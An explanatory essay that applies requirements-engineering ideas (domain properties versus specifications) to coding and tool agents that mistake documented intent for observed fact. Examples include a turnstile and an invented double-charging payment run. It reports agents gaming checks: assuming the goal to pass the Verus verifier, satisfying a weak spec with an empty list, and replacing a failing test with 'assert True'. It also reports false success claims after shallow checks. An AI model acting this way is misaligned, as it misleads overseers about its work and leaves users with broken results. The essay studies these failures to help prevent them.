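# How coding and tool-using agents mistake intended behavior for facts about the world

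## Requirements, domain properties and specifications

A coding agent is a program built around a language model that writes and changes software, runs it, and reads the output. Tool-using agents work in much the same way on other people's systems, where they query databases, send messages, and place orders. Both rely on statements about the systems they use, such as "this command overwrites the file" or "the service rejects a duplicate order". Some of those statements describe only what somebody intended, and the agent has seen no evidence that the system behaves that way. A *grounding failure* occurs when an agent acts on a statement about the environment that no observation of that environment supports. Engineers made this mistake long before language models existed, and requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a vocabulary for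 it. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, both then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed much of that vocabulary in the 1990s.

An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, running code and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model a text containing the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, until the model replies with a final message. The main product is often the changed code on the user's disk rather than this message, which only ends the turn. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: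 run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. Such an agent can run any command its user could type, including commands that change a remote database. Claude Code's undo function cannot reverse those changes.

### The machine and its environment

Zave recalls that she and Jackson began because basic matters such as control puzzled them, and they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these matters better. In their best-known worked example, a turnstile at a zoo, they start from what the customer wants and derive instructions a programmer could follow (*Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave, 1995).

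The thing to be built is called the *machine* rather than the "system", because "system" can mean the software and its computer, those plus the devices around them, or the whole arrangement including its users. The *environment* is the part of the world that the machine affects or depends on, and where people will judge its effects. The boundary between the two depends on the project. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that for the developers of an operating-system kernel, the other programs running on the same computer belong to the environment. Similarly, when an agent changes one web service, the environment includes software that the agent isn't building, such as the service's database, the libraries it calls and the payment company's software it sends requests to.

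*Shared phenomena* are events and states that belong to both the machine and its environment. A key press, for example, happens both at the keyboard and in the program. These phenomena make up the *interface*, which for software is usually a file, a command or an API (application programming interface, the set of calls that one program offers to others). The machine cannot directly observe or control the rest of the environment. In Jackson's example of a lift, the controller shares the motor switch and the floor sensors with the lift, but when a passenger tires of waiting and walks off, nothing happens at the interface.

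One side controls each event, meaning that it can start the event. Jackson and Zave think shared control is rare in the real world, and they split events that both sides can start into two kinds. The side that controls an event may still be unable to perform it. For example, a zoo visitor controls the push on a barrier, but a lock can prevent it.

Statements about the environment then divide by mood, a term from grammar. An *indicative* statement says what is the case whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, describes it as covering the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine". An *optative* statement says what somebody wants to be the case. Jackson and Zave never mix the two in one description, and they label each description IND or OPT because the wording alone doesn't settle the mood. "The barrier stays shut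 until someone pays" might report how a barrier behaves or how its owner would like it to behave. Labels are also more practical than marking the mood by grammatical form, because the optative descriptions come true once a machine is installed and working, and rewriting them all would be a nuisance. But without its label, an optative statement reads exactly like a statement of fact, and software documentation, a common source of beliefs about a tool, seldom has such labels.

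With these distinctions in place the three basic kinds of statement are short to define:

- A *requirement* (R) states what should become true in the environment. It is optative.
- A *domain property* (D) states what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. It is indicative.
- A *specification* (S) states how the machine should behave at its interface. It is optative too, but it mentions nothing beyond the interface.

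*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, illustrates requirements, domain properties and specifications with a locked door. The requirement is to keep unauthorized people out. The machine cannot tell who is at the door, so the specification is to unlock it when someone enters a valid password. To meet the requirement, this specification relies on a domain property, that authorized people remember their passwords and keep them secret. Easterbrook notes that the same design might work well in an office but fail in a care home whose residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

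### The zoo turnstile

The turnstile has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electrical connection. The hardware is already chosen, and the job is to write the software that controls it. When a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, it keeps rotating by itself and nudges the visitor into the zoo. A locking device, when engaged, stops the barrier from reaching that position. Jackson and Zave identify five kinds of event.

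| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A visitor moves the barrier to the intermediate position | Yes | Environment |
| Enter | The barrier goes fully home and the visitor is inside | No | Environment |
| Coin | A valid coin goes into the slot | Yes | Environment |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | Machine |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | Machine |

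Write Push#, Enter# and Coin# for the number of each event so far. The customer's first requirement, OPT1, is that entries never exceed payments:

Enter# ≤ Coin#, at all times.

The first requirement is an inequality because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class before anyone goes through. The second requirement, OPT2, is that people who have paid can get in. No machine could ensure this literally, since a queue or a police cordon might stop them, so Jackson and Zave read it as requiring that the machine not stop them.

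OPT1 cannot serve as a specification. A specification may mention only shared events, may constrain only events that the machine controls, and may set conditions only on what has already happened. OPT1 mentions entries, which no signal reports to the machine. The machine could satisfy it by making people insert coins, but it has no power over coins. And OPT1 covers every moment, including the moments after the machine's next action. All the machine can actually do is lock and unlock, and to get from there to entries Jackson and Zave need two facts about the turnstile:

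- IND1: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- IND2: while the turnstile is locked, no push can occur.

The derivation starts from IND1. If each entry needs its own push, and the next push has to wait for the entry before it, then the two counts never differ by more than one:

Push# − 1 ≤ Enter# ≤ Push#.

So it is enough for the machine to keep pushes from exceeding coins, because then

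Enter# ≤ Push# ≤ Coin#,

and OPT1 follows. Entries have dropped out of the machine's task, and only countable events remain. The new condition is a little stricter than the customer's, since it forbids an unpaid push even in the instant before the entry. Jackson and Zave see no way round that. Once a push has happened nothing can stop the entry, and nothing can make another coin appear.

The machine must therefore prevent a further push whenever Push# = Coin#, until another coin arrives. IND2 supplies the means, which is to have the turnstile locked at those times. The specification comes to five rules:

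- OPT3: Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock.
- OPT4: if the turnstile is locked and Push# = Coin#, do not unlock it.
- OPT5: if it is unlocked and Push# < Coin#, do not lock it.
- OPT6: if it is locked and Push# < Coin#, unlock it within 250 milliseconds.
- OPT7: if it is unlocked and Push# = Coin#, lock it within 760 milliseconds.

OPT5 and OPT6 protect visitors who have paid. The figure in OPT7 depends on another fact about the hardware, IND4: hydraulic damping causes a delay of at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. The machine should wait for some of that time before locking, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

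Jackson and Zave write all this in predicate logic. With v for an interval between two events and e for the event that ends it, OPT4 reads

∀v, e, n: ( Locked(v) ∧ Push#(v, n) ∧ Coin#(v, n) ∧ Ends(e, v) ) → ¬Unlock(e).

In words, if the turnstile is locked during v, and there were equal numbers of pushes and coins before v, then the event that ends v is not an Unlock. A programmer can implement this rule without knowing how turnstiles work.

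"Locked" here refers to a state defined in the original paper. The turnstile is in this state before the first Unlock signal and again after each Lock that follows an Unlock in the correct order. If the signals ever arrive out of turn, such as two Locks in a row, the turnstile enters a third state, which the paper leaves undescribed: "We do not know, and therefore must not describe, what will happen." The mechanism might break, ignore the extra signal, or jam permanently in one position. OPT3 requires the machine never to send signals out of turn, so the engineers don't need to know which would happen. If someone later discovers that the turnstile ignores extra signals, the engineers can add this to their description without retracting anything. An initial statement that a second Lock has no effect may well have been true of most turnstiles, but under an IND label it would have presented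 a guess as a finding.

### A correct program at a faulty turnstile

Suppose now that IND2 is false. The catch has worn, and a firm shove moves the barrier even when it is locked. All the counts are zero and the turnstile is locked. A visitor shoves the barrier and walks in, so Push# = 1, Enter# = 1 and Coin# = 0, which violates OPT1.

Yet the program has kept every rule. It sent no signals, so it sent none out of turn, and it did not unlock the turnstile. OPT5 and OPT7 concern an unlocked turnstile, and OPT6 concerns a locked one with a coin in credit, so none of the three applied. Testing the program against its specification would find no defect, and a more carefully written program that followed the same specification would let the same visitor in.

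When the next person pays, Coin# and Push# are both 1, so OPT4 forbids the machine to unlock. The program has already admitted someone who did not pay, and it now keeps the paying visitor out. The counts no longer reveal the error, because they show one coin and one entry.

In this case some evidence does reach the machine. Push is a shared event, and a Push signal from a locked turnstile contradicts IND2. The specification has no rule for that signal because the domain properties rule it out. Other false properties produce no evidence at the interface. In their University of Waterloo lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) move the turnstile to the gate of a public park and list more of the assumptions behind the design: nobody can jump the fence or burrow under it, the power never fails, and the coin box never fills up. A visitor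 who climbs the fence causes no event that the machine shares, so somebody has to look at the fence to find out.

An engineer could easily have found the worn catch before writing any software by locking the turnstile and pushing it. This would have been a *probe*, a quick observation made before acting to learn how the environment behaves. Once the machine was running, the zoo could have compared the number of people inside with the coins taken that morning. This would have been a *postcondition check*, a reading of the environment's state after acting to see whether the intended result holds. Testing the program against a simulated turnstile would not have revealed the fault if the simulated barrier never moved while locked. Such a simulation is a *mock*, a stand-in for a real component in a test, whose behavior the test's author writes. A contractor who declared the job finished because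 those tests passed would have reported a *false success*, a claim that a task is done when the state of the environment shows it is not.

### The satisfaction argument

The reasoning about the turnstile has a general form:

D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right side can be deduced from the left. If the environment has the properties in D and the machine behaves as S specifies, then R holds. In the turnstile example, D consists of IND1, IND2 and IND4, S of OPT3 to OPT7, and R of OPT1 and OPT2. Jackson and Zave concede that their own steps are too informal to count as a proof. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of deduction a *satisfaction argument* in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work.

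Authors use different letters for the domain properties, written D in the formula above. The turnstile paper uses E, for environment. Zave and Jackson's usual formula uses K, for domain knowledge, as does *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012). *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) also uses K, and applies the formula to language-model agents by putting the agent in the machine's place. This suits an agent that works through tools and writes no software, because its tool calls correspond to the Lock and Unlock signals and it depends on domain properties just as the turnstile controller does.

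Jackson insists that the formula states an entailment, not a further claim about the world. "If D and S hold, then R holds" could be read as another supposed fact about turnstiles, which would need its own evidence. Entailment means that R follows from D and S without any other knowledge of the environment. Anything the argument assumes about the environment must therefore be written in D, where a skeptic can check it.

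That the program meets S is a separate claim. It concerns code and the computer that runs it, and a programmer can establish it without knowing anything about zoos. For the customer to get what the customer wanted, the program must meet S, S and D must entail R, and D must be true. Easterbrook turns this into four questions. Two of them belong to *verification*, which checks a solution against the problem as stated:

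1. Does the program, running on a particular computer, satisfy the specification?
2. Does the specification satisfy the requirements, assuming that the domain properties hold?

The other two belong to *validation*, which checks the stated problem against the world:

3. Have we discovered and understood all the relevant requirements?
4. Have we discovered and understood all the relevant domain properties?

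Easterbrook says that, given precise enough descriptions, the verification questions have objective answers that software could in principle work out. He says validation is always subjective, because two people may assess what is true of the real world differently. This seems too strong for the fourth question. Whether a locked barrier moves is hardly a matter of opinion, and Jackson and Zave note that observation could prove either IND1 or IND2 false. Judgment is needed to decide whether the list of properties is complete, or whether the turnstile will still behave next year as it does today.

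Easterbrook's main example, which also comes from Jackson, is an aircraft that should allow reverse thrust only when it is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense that directly, so the specification ties reverse thrust to pulses from sensors on the wheels. The requirement follows logically from the specification and two domain properties: there are pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook mentions that several factors contributed. One was that the second domain property was false, even though the software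 met its specification.

The same gap can occur on the output side. Jackson attributes part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a control panel indicator that showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was wired to show whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, so it in effect showed the command, and the operators read it as the valve's position. Jackson's remedy is to write down, for every basic term in a description, how to recognize what it refers to in the world, so that "valve shut" could refer only to the actual position of the valve.

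A valid satisfaction argument, then, is no evidence about the world if D is false, and it may be easy to produce. When an argument fails, Godfrey and colleagues suggest strengthening the specification, strengthening the domain knowledge, or weakening the requirements. Strengthening the specification means more work for the programmer, and weakening the requirements means talking to the customer, but strengthening the domain knowledge can be as easy as writing one more sentence. If D also states that visitors never push before they have paid, a machine that unlocks the turnstile once and leaves it open all day satisfies OPT1. Every step of the deduction is valid, but real visitors can enter without paying. If the statements in D contradict one another, they entail any requirement, which is why the version of the formula in van Lamsweerde's review adds that all the statements must be consistent.

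Domain properties also differ in how reliable they are. In van Lamsweerde's account, some hold because of natural laws, so designs don't need to handle their failure. Others are hypotheses, which hold in the expected conditions but may fail outside them. The review describes a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, which speeds up the motor and releases the handbrake. An agent that works with other people's software relies almost entirely on hypotheses, such as the expectation that a service will return dates next week in the same format it used today.

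## What the error is and the five forms it takes

An agent makes this mistake when it relies on a hypothesis about other people's software with no evidence, only because somebody has written that the software ought to behave that way. Relying on a hypothesis is not a mistake in itself. For example, an agent that called a service yesterday and read the dates in the reply has some evidence about the dates it will get next week.

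An agent makes the error when it uses a statement as a domain property and its only support for the statement is what someone intends or expects. The intention or expectation may come from the customer who asked for the result, the company that wrote the manual, or the agent itself, if it planned the program it is now describing. The definition of a grounding failure mentions only the missing observation of the environment, while this one also includes what the agent relied on instead.

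The definition depends on whether the agent has support for the statement, so the statement may well be true. An agent that trusts a manual makes the same error whether the manual is right or wrong. The error is likely to go unnoticed when the manual is right, so a count of failed tasks will understate how often agents make it. The definition also requires the agent to use the statement as a domain property. An agent has not done so if it notes a behavior the manual describes, marks it as unchecked, and writes code that works whether or not the behavior occurs.

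As with the zoo's barrier, the wording of a statement gives no warning. The University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods*, a lecture slide on Jackson's distinction, has this formula about an escalator:

∀x ( OnEscalator(x) → ∃y ( PairOfShoes(y) ∧ IsWearing(x, y) ) )

The formula means that everyone on the escalator is wearing a pair of shoes. If this is a wish, the designers have to decide what happens when a barefoot passenger steps on. A programmer who took it for a fact would have no reason to consider barefoot passengers, and the program would have no branch for them. A reviewer could read every line of the program and find nothing wrong, because the fault is a missing case.

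### A payment run

In an invented example, a shop asks an agent to charge each of 1,000 unpaid $40 orders exactly once through a payment company's API. When a request gets no reply, the caller cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so resending the request risks a second charge. The caller can include a key, a piece of text it chooses, with each request. According to the company's documentation, the service never makes a second charge for the same key.

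The agent writes a program that sends a request for each order, with the order number as the key. If ten seconds pass without a reply, the program sends the request again. The satisfaction argument is short:

- R: every order has exactly one charge.
- D1: the service sooner or later reports success for each order, and only if a charge for that order exists.
- D2: however many requests carry the same key, the service makes at most one charge for them.
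- S: for each order, send the request, repeat it with the same key until a success reply arrives, and then stop.

S and D1 give at least one charge per order, and D2 gives at most one.

But D2 is false. The protection does not work, and the service charges for every request it receives. Of the requests, 970 get a prompt reply. The other 30 time out after the service has taken the money, so the program resends each one and gets a success reply. The payment company now holds 970 + (30 × 2) = 1,030 charges, worth $41,200. Thirty customers have paid $80 each, and the shop has taken $1,200 too much.

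The agent even fetches the list of charges and searches for any order number that appears twice. The service returns this list in pages of 100, oldest first, and the time-outs began later in the run. The first page holds 100 charges for 100 different orders. The agent finds no duplicates and reports that it has charged every order once.

### When the requirement is among the premises

Suppose that while writing the retry code, the agent reasons that a retry is safe because an order only ever has one charge. That sentence is R, and the agent has put it into D. Any statement follows from itself, and adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Hence:

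if R ∈ D, then D, S ⊢ R for every S.

The argument applies equally to the program above, to one that sends every request five times, and to one that does nothing, which would leave the shop with 1,000 unpaid orders. The conclusion no longer depends on S, so the argument cannot help anyone choose between a good program and a bad one.

Computer-checked proofs offer real examples, because a verifier needs every premise in writing. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has a command called assume, which adds a statement to the premises without proof. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that such commands exist for trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, which lie outside the verified code. They are therefore meant for stating D. But an agent trying to get past the verifier can assume the statement it should prove, and Verus will then report no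 errors.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) includes an example of code written by a language model. The function should return true exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold. The model's code loops through the list and returns false if it finds a number that is too large. After the loop, the model had to prove that all the numbers were below the threshold, but it assumed this instead. The loop looks correct, but with that assumption the proof would also have succeeded for a loop that checked only the first number.

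To prevent this, Strelbytska and colleagues compare the agent's proof with the original task and reject any command of this kind that the agent has added, so the agent can reason from D but not extend it. They also run the verifier on each task with the proof left blank. Of 13,608 properties that a language model had translated into Verus and judged provable, they discarded 1,235 as trivial because the verifier accepted them without a proof.

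A similar test for a satisfaction argument is to delete S and check whether R still follows. If it does, D may restate R, or the statements in D may contradict one another, in which case everything follows from them. R may also already hold, so nobody needs to build anything.

Benchmark designers have met the case where R already holds. τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff and grades them mainly by whether the database ends up in the correct state. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should refuse, so the database should stay unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure slightly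 lower, at 5 of 115 tasks. Some designers now test a do-nothing agent before they publish. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of errands across several online services, such an agent succeeded on none of the 397 tasks.

Asking whether a statement would hold if nobody built anything does not catch every mistake. The shop requires that every order has a charge and that no order has two. With no program, no order has a charge, so "no order has two charges" is true, and an agent that asked only this question might file the statement under D. Genuine domain properties can also be prohibitions. Jackson and Zave note that their rule about pushes and entries alternating would remain true if nobody ever pushed the barrier. The University of Waterloo glossary defines an indicative statement as one that holds without the machine or in spite of it. To apply the second half of that definition and tell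 the two kinds of statement apart, the agent should also ask whether the statement would still hold if the program were badly written. A careless program can send two requests for one order, and at this payment company the order then has two charges. So "no order has two charges" belongs in R.

A useless program can also pass because the specification is too weak, which is a different fault. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), on writing programs together with proofs of their correctness, describes a task to sort a list of numbers and remove the duplicates. The formal specification required that a number be in the result if and only if it is in the original list and occurs exactly once in the result. A language model found that it could satisfy this by always returning an empty list, because no number is then in the result and both sides of the condition are false for every number. *Verified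 but Vacuous* (2026) reports a related problem in which programs passed a verifier although their stated guarantees referred to nothing in the intended specification. Looking more closely at the environment would not help in either case. Somebody has to rewrite the specification or tie the guarantee to it.

### The agent's interface and the program's interface

An agent that writes software has two interfaces to consider. The payment program interacts with its environment through the payment company's API and depends on how the service treats repeated keys. The agent interacts with its own environment through its tools and depends on different domain properties, such as whether its editing tool saved the file or whether the output on its screen is complete.

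The agent's environment also includes the program. Jackson draws the boundary partly between what is given and what someone has yet to construct, so a program becomes part of what is given once it is written. For an agent, this can happen within minutes. While the agent is writing the retry code, "the program repeats the request with the same key" is part of S. When the agent later decides whether to run the program on 1,000 live orders, the same sentence is a claim about a file on a disk, and it may be false.

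The agent and its program also have different evidence. The program receives every reply from the payment company, while the agent reads only what the program prints. But the agent can also send a trial request or look up the shop's balance, which the program does only if someone has written code for it.

### The five forms and their checks

The five forms differ in what the agent uses instead of an observation. Each has a check that would either provide the missing observation or show that the agent needs one.

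| Form | What the agent uses as a domain property | Check | In the payment run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A requirement | Ask whether it would be true if nobody built anything, or if somebody built the program badly | Imagine a program that sends every request twice |
| 2 | Another party's documentation | Call the real interface on a telling case | Send two requests with the same key and count the charges |
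| 3 | The usual behavior of such interfaces | Read the actual response or record | See whether the list of charges continues on another page |
| 4 | The agent's own specification, taken as a fact about its program | Run the program | Make a request time out and watch what the program does |
| 5 | The program's action, taken as proof that R holds | Read the resulting state by another route | Compare the account total with $40,000 |

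The check on a requirement is the only one that needs no tool call. A moment's thought would have stopped the agent from defending the retry with "an order only ever has one charge". If pressed for a reason, the agent might have cited the documented keys instead. It would then have been relying on what the payment company intended rather than what the shop intended, so it would have needed a different check.

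To check a statement in documentation, the agent needs a test whose result depends on whether the statement is true. A single request produces one charge whether or not the duplicate protection works, so even 970 successful single requests are no evidence about it. Two requests with the same key should produce one charge if the protection works and two if it doesn't. The agent could try this on one live order, at the risk of having to refund $40. If the protection failed only after time-outs, though, two requests in quick succession might still produce one charge. A better test would be to break off the first request before the reply arrives and then repeat it, since that is when the program will rely on the protection. Many payment companies also offer a test version of their service, but a result there is evidence about the live service only to the extent that the two behave alike.

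*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that some constraints on an API appear only in its documentation, so an agent almost has to start from the text, but it may also stop there. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of recorded sessions with coding agents, contrasts them with human developers, who are often described as reading the documentation, applying it and checking the result. The study observed agents reading the documentation but did not observe them checking the result.

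The list of charges shows how the usual behavior of interfaces can mislead an agent. Many list commands return the whole list, and the agent assumed that this one did too. It could have checked this without another call, because the response held exactly 100 charges after a run of 1,000 orders, and such a response normally includes a marker that more pages follow. But the agent searched the response only for duplicates.

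*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case involving an agent built on earlier Gemini models. The researchers asked the agent whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent. One piece tested a variable by calling has_value() and the other by calling IsEmpty(). The agent answered that they were equivalent, because by common convention such functions "are designed to be logical opposites". It had inferred how these two functions behaved from how people usually design such functions, without reading the code that determined their behavior. When the researchers gave it the definitions of both functions, it still reasoned incorrectly, so fetching the evidence is not always enough.

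In a milder version, an agent applies a true statement to cases where it doesn't hold. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write documentation, quotes an agent's claim that Helm 4, a program for installing and upgrading other software, does both by default with a method called Server-Side Apply. That is correct for new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches it. The agent explained this further down, but its opening statement gave readers the wrong default for such software.

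This form fits the definition least well, because experience with other interfaces is a kind of evidence, and programmers routinely rely on it. It is a good guide to what to look for, but it consists of observations of those other interfaces, so it supports only an expectation about the one at hand.

An agent can be wrong about its own program. Suppose S also requires the program to write the order number of every request that times out to a review file. After the run there is no such file, and the agent concludes that no request timed out. But the retry code handles each time-out before the line that writes the file can run. One trial with a request that never gets a reply would have revealed this. A mock of the payment service would be enough for that trial, because the question is about the program, but the mock could not show how the real service treats repeated keys.

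A specification can also be true of a program at first and become false later. Strelbytska and colleagues describe this for TLA+, a language in which engineers write mathematical descriptions of systems such as databases. The description and the code are separate documents in different languages. Engineers who change the code don't have to revise the description, and they have no way to check that the two still match.

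One way to keep predictions separate from results in an agent's record is to make the agent label them. *ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to begin each response by predicting whether their command will run without crashing and, if there is a test, whether it will pass. The agent then marks the prediction "trust" if it stands by it, or "abstain" if it is unsure and will read the real outcome before relying on it. A "trust" label only measures confidence, so an agent that acted on it without reading the outcome would knowingly be treating a prediction as a result.

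When the payment run ends, the program has 1,000 success replies, one for each order. They show that the program did what S required, but the agent treats them as showing that R holds. Park calls this the flawed assumption that "execution equals success". The operators at Three Mile Island made much the same error when they mistook the command sent to a valve for the valve's position.

Jackson gives a more everyday example, a warehouse that stores widgets. The *expected* stock is defined as all recorded receipts minus all recorded issues, so anyone with the records can calculate it. The *actual* stock is the number of widgets in the building, which someone has to count. To say that the two are equal is to make a further claim about the world, for example that no widgets have been stolen. In the payment run, the expected number of charges is 1,000, which the agent can get from the program's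 log without contacting the payment company, but the actual number is 1,030.

The check therefore has to use another route. Reading the log again would produce 1,000 again. Going through all eleven pages of the list would give 1,030, and so would dividing the account total of $41,200 by $40. The total has the advantage of not depending on the agent's understanding of pages. A web page that displayed the first 100 charges from the same list would only look like a second route. For booking travel, Park suggests looking for the confirmation email after the booking call.

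Benchmark designers have reached the same conclusion about grading. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a set of tasks for robots, gives credit for a command or a declaration of success only when the required physical conditions hold. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes many runs in which the agent's final reply was acceptable but its actions were not. Checking the final state also catches problems whose cause nobody suspected. The agent could have found the extra $1,200 this way even if it had no doubts about keys, time-outs or its own code, but only after 30 customers had paid twice.

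### Hard cases

It is not always clear which statements are about a fixed environment. In *Respect the Spec*, a 2025 note on the weak points of AI coding tools, the programmer Edward Yang writes that code dealing with an external system has to conform to the API that exists, "not some wishful thinking version that directly gives you what you want". But Yang first asks which parts of a system you can change, and an agent can often change quite a lot.

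Suppose the agent wants to rely on the shop's own database refusing a second payment record for the same order. If the database has no such rule but the agent has permission to add one, the statement belongs in S, because the agent can make it true and then confirm this by trying to insert a second record. The agent can't add the rule to the payment company's service, so writing code as if the rule existed there is wishful thinking.

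A file that an agent has permission to edit can still contain domain properties, because other programs may depend on what is in it. In one of Yang's examples, a public function returned a set of labeled values, one of them labeled "pass". While adding type information to the file, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose a notation that does not allow that label, since "pass" is a reserved word in the programming language, so it renamed the label "pass_". The old label was a domain property for any program that looks up "pass", and the agent made it false. In another of Yang's examples, Sonnet could not fix a failing test and replaced its contents with "assert True", a line that always succeeds. This did not change the program's behavior, but it removed a means of observing it. More recent agents also alter code they should have preserved, according to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026).

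Now suppose that the payment company has signed a contract obliging it to make its service match its documentation. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of statement an *expectation*. It prescribes how some part of the environment should behave, although the machine cannot enforce it. His example is that drivers shall press the accelerator when they want to start. Expectations are legitimate premises in a satisfaction argument, but he distinguishes them from descriptions of how things are and says that specific actions may be needed to enforce them.

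A contract is one such action. It gives the company a reason to keep the duplicate protection working, and gives the shop a claim to compensation if it does not work. That makes D2 more likely to be true and may make the risk acceptable, but the contract will not stop the 30 customers from paying twice if the protection fails. The agent has still observed nothing about repeated keys, so it makes the error if it records D2 as a fact rather than as an expectation backed by a contract.

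Someone who maintains the service uses the same documentation differently. *SWE-sweep* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents look for bugs in software projects. Its sources of expected behavior include a project's user documentation and any published standard that a module claims to implement. If the code doesn't match the documentation, the code has a bug. This use of documentation is correct because the agent treats it as a statement of what should happen and compares it with what does happen. An agent that took the documentation as fact would assume that the code matched it and would have no reason to look for a mismatch.

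Installed systems raise a different difficulty, since a requirement that a system meets is also a true description of the world. If a zoo's turnstile has worked for a year, entries have never exceeded payments in that time, and the zoo may have records to prove it. An agent estimating the number of visitors from the takings can use this as a domain property, because the turnstile and its controller are both part of that agent's environment. Another agent, assigned to write a new controller for the turnstile, reads the same records, concludes that visitors do not enter without paying, and leaves out the code that locks the barrier.

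The second agent still meets the definition, even though it has an observation, because its records show how visitors behaved while the old controller was locking the barrier. The agent has only the zoo's wish that people should pay as a guide to the turnstile without that controller. Jackson says the distinction between indicative and optative is between what the environment guarantees and what the machine has to guarantee at the same moment, not between earlier and later. Once the new controller replaces the old one, keeping out people who have not paid is its job, however long the old one did it.

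Jackson adds that the domain properties that matter are those that will hold once the machine is in operation, and that the machine may itself change them. A probe made beforehand can therefore mislead. The payment service, for example, might answer a single trial request immediately and slow down only when a program sends it 1,000 in a few minutes. The program would then have caused the time-outs. The agent would have made a mistaken prediction, but not the error defined here, because it relied on an observation of the service before the run and not only on somebody's intention.

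Finally, in some environments a description cannot be wrong. Suppose the payment service is a simulation, defined to behave exactly as its description says. "A repeated key creates no further charge" is then a definition, and Jackson and Zave point out that observation cannot falsify a definition. Reading the description is a way of observing this environment, so an agent that relies on it makes no error unless it applies the conclusion to the real payment company.

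Few simulations are like this. Usually someone has written the program to match a description, and the program may have bugs, so the description is again a statement of intent. *Building to the Test* (2026) avoids this problem by using a running program as the specification. The researchers gave a coding agent a working data table, written with one web toolkit, and asked it to reproduce the table's behavior with another. Correct behavior is whatever the original table does, and 222 hidden tests compare the copy with it. The agent can run the original to check how the table should respond to a click.

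Even when a text defines the whole environment, its consequences may differ from what its writer intended. Strelbytska and colleagues gave an agent a published TLA+ description of a protocol for electing a leader among a group of computers, and asked it to prove that there are never two leaders in the same term. The agent replied that this was false and produced a ten-step sequence of events that ended with two leaders. A reviewing agent retraced the sequence and found that its first step was impossible. To start an election, a computer has to send a message to each of the others, but the description required the set of messages after that step to equal two different sets at once. With three or more computers, the protocol can therefore never leave its initial state, and the property is true because no election ever starts.

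## Documentation taken for the behavior of a tool

Few of the tools that agents use come with a mathematical description. Usually they come with a text that someone, perhaps the software's author, wrote about them. For the provider, this text is a specification of what the tool should do, but an agent that calls the tool needs a domain property, a fact about what the tool does. For example, the payment company's sentence about repeated keys is an instruction to its own engineers, but the shop's agent took it as a fact.

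The sentence can serve both purposes if the provider's software does what the text describes, the text covers the case at hand, and nothing relevant has changed since someone wrote it. When one of these conditions fails, the document is wrong, does not cover the case or is out of date.

### False, silent and outdated documents

Many recent examples come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Each tool has a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model chooses a tool from this text alone, because it cannot read the code while planning. MCP has no mechanism for checking the text against the code.

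Some of the descriptions they found are false. According to one, a tool that places orders on an exchange first asks for the user's explicit approval, but the code submits the order immediately. According to another, a tool converts PDF files on the user's own computer, but the code uploads them to an outside service. A description can also conflict with the tool's list of inputs. In *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) found a music search whose "year" field accepts only whole numbers, although according to its description, callers should enter "dontcare" for songs from any year.

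A *silent* document leaves out part of what a tool does. One tool in Shi and colleagues' collection saves program code to a file, as described, but also changes the file's permissions, which the description omits.

An *outdated* document was correct when written. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* examined skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Among 1,022 inconsistencies in skills from GitHub, 92 involved a dead link, a changed outside service or a library that had changed versions. The real share of outdated documents is probably higher, because a mismatch between a document and its code isn't enough to determine whether the document was ever correct.

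False, incomplete and outdated documentation each call for a different check. An agent can test a false statement, but where the documentation omits a behavior, the agent tends to assume the tool does whatever similar tools usually do. If the documentation is out of date, the results of earlier tests may be too.

### How often documents and tools disagree

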